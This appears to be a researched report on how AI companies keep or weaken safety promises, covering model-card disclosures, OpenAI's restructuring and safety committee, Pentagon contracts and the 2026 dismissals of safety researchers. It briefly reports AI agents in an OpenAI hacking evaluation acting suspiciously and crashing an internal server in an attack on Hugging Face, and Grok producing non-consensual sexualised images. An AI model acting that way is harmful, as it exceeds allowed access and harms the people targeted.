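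In PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), the lawmakers quoted Google's promises from the Seoul text. Google had promised to assess risks "before deploying" a model, with independent evaluators where appropriate. It had also promised "public transparency" about the process and disclosure of "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders were involved. The lawmakers said that calling a model experimental made no difference if anyone on the internet could use it.

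They were right about the label, since a model can do the same harm whatever its maker calls it. But the passages they quoted don't set a deadline for a report or require one on the day of release. Google's delay defeated much of the purpose of the promise, because people used the model for weeks without knowing what the tests had found, but it didn't clearly breach the wording.

The complaint about outside testing is stronger. When journalists asked, Google refused to confirm whether bodies such as UK AISI had tested the model, and the first model card gave no substantive detail on the subject. The Seoul signatories had promised to explain exactly this. Google DeepMind told Nolan in August that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by U.K. AISI", that Gemini 2.5 was no exception, and that it was keeping its commitments. Google had now named UK AISI, five months late, but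 still didn't say whether the testing took place before the public got access. The lawmakers had asked Google for the testing dates and for a fixed timetable for future reports.

### Meta and xAI

Nolan wrote that the model card for Meta's leading Llama 4 model was about as short and thin as Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that safety researchers criticised it too. That is evidence of weak reporting, but it doesn't show how thoroughly Meta tested the model.

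xAI's chatbot, Grok, was already producing sexualised images of people without their consent when Hashim and Ford headlined Transformer's Weekly Briefing of 9 January 2026 "Why hasn't anyone stopped Grok?" xAI introduced new restrictions. Transformer later summarised other outlets' reporting that, by early February, Reuters had found Grok still usually produced such images on request and The Verge had found it readily undressed men in photographs. The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk had pressed staff to loosen controls on sexual content to keep users engaged. Britain's data-protection regulator opened an investigation into Grok.

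These images don't show that xAI broke the Seoul commitments, which deal with severe risks, but xAI did announce a remedy that failed a simple check by reporters. Transformer noted that by April, xAI's parent company, SpaceX, was reportedly warning prospective investors that it could lose access to some markets because of investigations into the images. Fear of losing customers may influence the company more than its safety promises have.

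### The companies' grades and their own accounts

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a C+ for safety and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each. Meta rose from sixth to fourth among nine companies. xAI fell from fourth to seventh and received a failing grade, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping promises to pause.

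Seven outside reviewers assign the grades, using 37 indicators in six categories. They rely mostly on public documents and on a survey the institute sends to the companies. Meta was among the five that completed it, while xAI did not respond. A company that publishes little will tend to score badly even if it does good work in private, so the grades are more reliable as a measure of openness than of danger.

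The reviewers are not neutral either. They include prominent researchers who have long warned about advanced AI, such as Stuart Russell. The institute is the campaign group that helps fund Transformer's publisher. Mistral, a French company that received a failing grade, told Axios that the method penalises developers who let customers download models and add their own safeguards.

OpenAI's account of its own record is much more favourable. In *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, published before the Paris summit of February 2025, it listed system cards for models including GPT-4o and o1, and said that the US and British government institutes had tested o1. Both the account and the grades could be accurate, because OpenAI was listing what it had done and the reviewers were judging whether it was enough.

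Within months, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. It said the model was "not a frontier model" because its o3 and o4-mini models did better on many benchmarks. That is a defensible reason to write a shorter report but a weaker reason to write none, because a model can be capable of harm without being its company's best.

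## Who controls AI companies, and what happens when employees object?

A safety promise is more likely to survive commercial pressure if someone with power over the company insists on it, such as a board, a government or the researchers whose skills the company needs. OpenAI is unusual because a nonprofit appoints the directors of its business and can halt the release of a model. This arrangement took its present form on 28 October 2025, when the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose a restructuring that OpenAI had wanted for more than a year.

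### OpenAI before and after the restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human abilities, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. The nonprofit managed this business and capped investors' profits at 100 times their original stake. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit, so the public would get most of the money if AGI made OpenAI enormously rich.

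In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to separate its business from its nonprofit. The business would run itself, and the nonprofit would become a charity working on health care, education and science. But OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and headquartered in California, and the attorney general of either state could have sued to stop the plan. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity.

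Under the final deal, the business is a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, has 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft has 27%, and employees and other investors have about 47%, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. The deal replaced the profit caps with a warrant, which gives the Foundation the right to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, though OpenAI hasn't said how many.

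OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had argued that the caps made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". The journalist Garrison Lovely objected in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* that the caps would affect investors only if OpenAI did extraordinarily well. He saw the effort to remove them as a sign that investors now thought such success was possible. Transformer cited the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thought a fair price would have given the nonprofit more than half of the company. That estimate is hard to judge while the size of the warrant is secret.

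### Who can halt a release

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a model, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee can also demand safeguards, and it reviews how OpenAI develops and deploys models. These powers are among the conditions in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board. On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

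California secured similar terms, along with regular meetings between OpenAI and the attorneys general's offices. The attorneys general can go to court if OpenAI breaks these conditions, which makes them much firmer than the promises the company made in Seoul.

Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the nonprofit "remains in control of the for-profit". In its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the restructuring, called the result "a substantial improvement" on the 2024 proposal but "still inherently contrary to OpenAI’s charitable mission".

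The coalition's description is more accurate. The nonprofit used to manage the whole business, but now it appoints the directors and has authority over safety decisions. The directors have no explicit duty to put the mission first on other matters where it might conflict with profit, such as lobbying.

The nonprofit's power over the directors is also limited. Transformer's explainer reported that the nonprofit alone could appoint and remove them, but only the power to appoint is exclusive. As Not For Private Gain pointed out, shareholders can also remove up to a third of the board in any 12 months by a two-thirds vote. If votes follow shares, the other shareholders could do this without the Foundation, though holders of about nine-tenths of the remaining shares would have to agree. When the deal closed, everyone on the Foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so they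 would have to supervise themselves.

Kolter testified in 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, that its questions had delayed others, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) found this encouraging but noted that the public doesn't know when or why the delays happened. The committee's members work part-time, and by September the coalition had found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. OpenAI had also not named a second director to serve only on the Foundation's board, which the agreement required within a year.

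The attack on Hugging Face in July raised a more serious doubt about the committee's oversight. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a hacking evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the evaluations three days later. The committee could have demanded safeguards, because its authority covers models in development. OpenAI says the committee will oversee the investigation, but the public doesn't know whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs.

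Investors may influence OpenAI more than its formal structure suggests. In the opening piece of a March 2026 Weekly Briefing, Jasper Jackson argued that OpenAI and Anthropic both needed successful stock-market flotations, which would probably decide whether they had the momentum to keep developing more powerful models (Jackson, in *The two fronts in the OpenAI and Anthropic battle*). He was writing about their rivalry, not their safety rules. But if he is right, the directors on a safety committee would know that delaying an important model could threaten the company's funding.

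Anthropic is under similar pressure. According to *Think people hate AI now?* (Jackson, Ford and Irwin, 2026), by late August it could expect to raise more than $100 billion from its own IPO. At SpaceX, which now includes xAI, Elon Musk has even more control. Transformer noted in the spring that the company was reportedly telling investors that nobody but Musk could fire him as chief executive and chairman.

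### Musk's lawsuit

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years and now runs a competitor. He sued OpenAI, claiming that Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, had broken a promise to keep it a nonprofit. Fortune (2026) reported that he wanted the court to undo the for-profit structure and award $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust. Only two of his original 26 claims, unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust, reached the jury.

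Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, the Weekly Briefing of 1 May 2026, covered the first week of the trial in its unsigned news list. Musk told the court that nobody should be allowed "to steal a charity". OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, replied that they were in court because Musk "didn’t get his way at OpenAI". Musk presented himself as an advocate of AI safety, but when a lawyer asked whether he knew what a safety card was, he reportedly smiled and asked, "Why would it be a card?"

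The jury took two hours to decide Elon Musk had sued too late. *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial* (Swift and Miller, 2026) reports that the jury found he had known about OpenAI's conduct before 5 August 2021, three years before he filed the case. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict on 18 May and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She also dismissed a claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI break its obligations. Microsoft welcomed the decision and said the facts and timeline had "long been clear".

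OpenAI therefore won without the court deciding whether the company had betrayed its charitable purpose. Musk's lawyers were preparing an appeal by late May and might still pursue separate antitrust claims (Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*). For now, the attorneys general are the main outsiders who can enforce OpenAI's mission.

### Anthropic's refusal and OpenAI's contract

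The federal government has a different kind of power over AI companies, as a customer that can also punish them. In February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on 27 February to lift its bans on using Claude for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said it didn't intend to use AI in those ways but wanted the right to "all lawful use", according to *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (Bond and Brumfiel, 2026). Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk and demanded that military contractors stop working with it.

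Shakeel Hashim explained the dispute in Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage*, using reporting on the negotiations from The New York Times and The Atlantic. The hardest issue was data that companies sell openly, such as records of Americans' movements and web browsing. Anthropic was willing to let the National Security Agency use Claude on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, but it wanted a binding promise that the Pentagon would not use Claude on this commercial data. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official handling the talks, said that cutting off publicly available information would harm military readiness.

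Anthropic was concerned that surveillance can be legal and still be dangerous, so a promise to obey the law would not rule out what it feared. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it bought smartphone location data and didn't think it needed a warrant. People could never read all such records, but AI could combine them to show what millions of citizens do and believe.

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the talks collapsing. Altman had already told staff that he would draw the same red lines as Anthropic, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). OpenAI said its contract protected those red lines, a claim Hashim thought was "misleading at best". The contract allowed all lawful uses and ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with"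 existing legal authorities. Hashim pointed out that almost any constraint might satisfy this wording, and that the agencies might not regard data that anyone can buy as private.

OpenAI's staff defended the deal, but their explanations were inconsistent. Katrina Mulligan, who leads its national security partnerships, first said that the Pentagon had no legal authority for such surveillance. She later conceded that OpenAI "can’t protect against a government agency buying commercially available data sets". She still said that the contract prohibited mass domestic surveillance, but did not respond when Hashim asked where it did so. Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, said the Pentagon shared the company's interpretation but could not point to a clause. In a personal post, *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), he wrote that he would prefer OpenAI not to do this kind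 of work.

OpenAI also said that it kept full control of the model's technical safeguards and would have engineers working with the Pentagon. This is its best argument, because a model that refuses a task may be more useful than a vague contract clause. But Hashim quoted Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government contracts, who said it was unclear which would prevail if a safeguard blocked a lawful use. Hashim wrote three days after the deal, when the public had seen only parts of the contract. Still, OpenAI had the full text, so it should have been able to show where it contained the protection the company claimed.

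The government blacklisted Anthropic for refusing, though the company won an injunction in March. Kelsey Piper, whom Transformer quoted during the dispute, argued that the government could threaten Anthropic only because the company had prepared its systems for classified work. "Everyone else is taking notes," she wrote. Hashim later argued that the ban also hurt the Pentagon, which needed access to every leading AI tool (Hashim, in *The Pentagon is already suffering the consequences of banning Anthropic*).

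By the end of April, the White House was reportedly also asking Anthropic not to give more customers access to its hacking model, Mythos. Hashim thought the government should have a say over such models, but he objected to the method because no law gave the White House this authority and it had set no threshold for intervening. Anthropic could have ignored the request, but that would have risked further damage to its relationship with the government.

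### Google's researchers find out from the news

Google signed its own Pentagon contract on 27 April 2026, covering classified work for "any lawful governmental purpose". Celia Ford reported employees' reactions in Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*. One Google DeepMind researcher said that senior managers had repeatedly told staff the company would not give in to the Pentagon. Over 100 employees had urged Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to refuse any deal that crossed the red lines on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and more than 600 had signed a protest letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Employees learned of the deal from news articles that colleagues shared in group chats.

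Under the contract, Google's models "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no right to veto lawful government decisions. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, wrote on X that "should not" places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. He also thought the contract obliged Google to remove safeguards that got in the way of a lawful purpose. This would make the contract weaker than OpenAI's deal as OpenAI describes it. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) also described Google's terms as reportedly more permissive.

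Google came closest to announcing its Pentagon AI deal in an internal newsletter, where Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, wrote that the company strongly supported "the consensus that has emerged in the field regarding lawful use of AI". He didn't mention that a deal was coming. The Next Web reported that Google's public-sector division later confirmed the deal, and the company defended it, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*.

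Some researchers criticised their employer by name. Alex Turner of Google DeepMind called the terms "shameful" and said he had spent two months trying to prevent them, Fortune (2026) reported. His colleague Andreas Kirsch wrote that he felt "incredibly ashamed". In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former researcher recalls that Dean publicly backed Anthropic in its court case but, as far as the researcher could tell, did not use his influence to stop Google's deal.

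In 2018, protests by Google employees led the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In 2024, Google fired more than two dozen people after protests against its contract with Israel. Ford cited both cases and treated the new deal as another test of how much influence AI researchers have. They had very little this time, even though Google depends on their skills.

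### From exit contracts to whistleblower protection

In 2024, OpenAI went further by pressing departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements that forbade them from ever criticising the company, even on the basis of public facts. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. When this became public that May, OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms (Bullock and Arnold, *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, 2025).

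The apology removed the immediate threat but left other companies free to propose similar contracts. Weeks later, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public about serious risks. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because those laws mostly protect people who report crimes, and much of what worried the signatories was legal. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research on the risks of AGI.

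California's SB 53 was partly a response to this gap. While it was still a bill, Bullock and Mackenzie Arnold wrote that it would prohibit retaliation against whistleblowers who disclose information about "critical risks" from the most advanced AI. The state's existing law protected only reports of lawbreaking. A federal bill introduced in 2025 would protect reports of lawbreaking, of security weaknesses that could let outsiders steal a company's models or secrets, and of dangers to the public. It would also void any contract in which an employee gave up these protections. But an employee who warned of a danger that breaks no law would be protected only if the danger was specific and substantial, and only if the warning went to government officials or someone within the company, not to a journalist or a watchdog group.

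These limits exist because a company has to keep some secrets from competitors and thieves. They also mean the law helps employees least when they think the public, rather than a regulator, needs to know.

### The resignations and dismissals of 2026

The disputes at OpenAI continued after SB 53 took effect. In February 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had fired a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica (summarised in KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*). OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex, which she called "absolutely false". The timing of her dismissal alone doesn't show which account is right.

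Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). The details come from Fortune, Axios and the Associated Press rather than from Transformer. According to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), Coxon had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he thought both were more focused on beating each other than on acting responsibly.

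He warned about where the race was heading and did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a particular promise. He told Axios, in *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". He left after four months, two months before he would have received any shares, so he had nothing to gain from exaggerating how powerful its models were. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which he also criticised.

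OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers a few weeks later is harder to judge. The company fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni after accusing them of mishandling confidential information, including by sharing material with an outside safety organisation (Kanchwala (2026), in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*). The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals first, and the Associated Press gives the fullest account of both sides (Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

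On 9 October, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three people it dismissed had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what the information was.

Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, the evaluation group the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed the company had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

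OpenAI may have had a legitimate reason, since permission to talk to an evaluator doesn't necessarily include permission to share every document. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* describes an earlier case in which the company dismissed staff on similar grounds. But OpenAI has given the public no way to check whether the rules were clear or the breach was serious.

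The researchers also feared that the way OpenAI talked about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly. That could happen even if the company's account is correct, because employees who don't know exactly what the three did wrong may decide it is safest to tell outside evaluators as little as possible. METR's investigation depended on employees being willing to talk to it.
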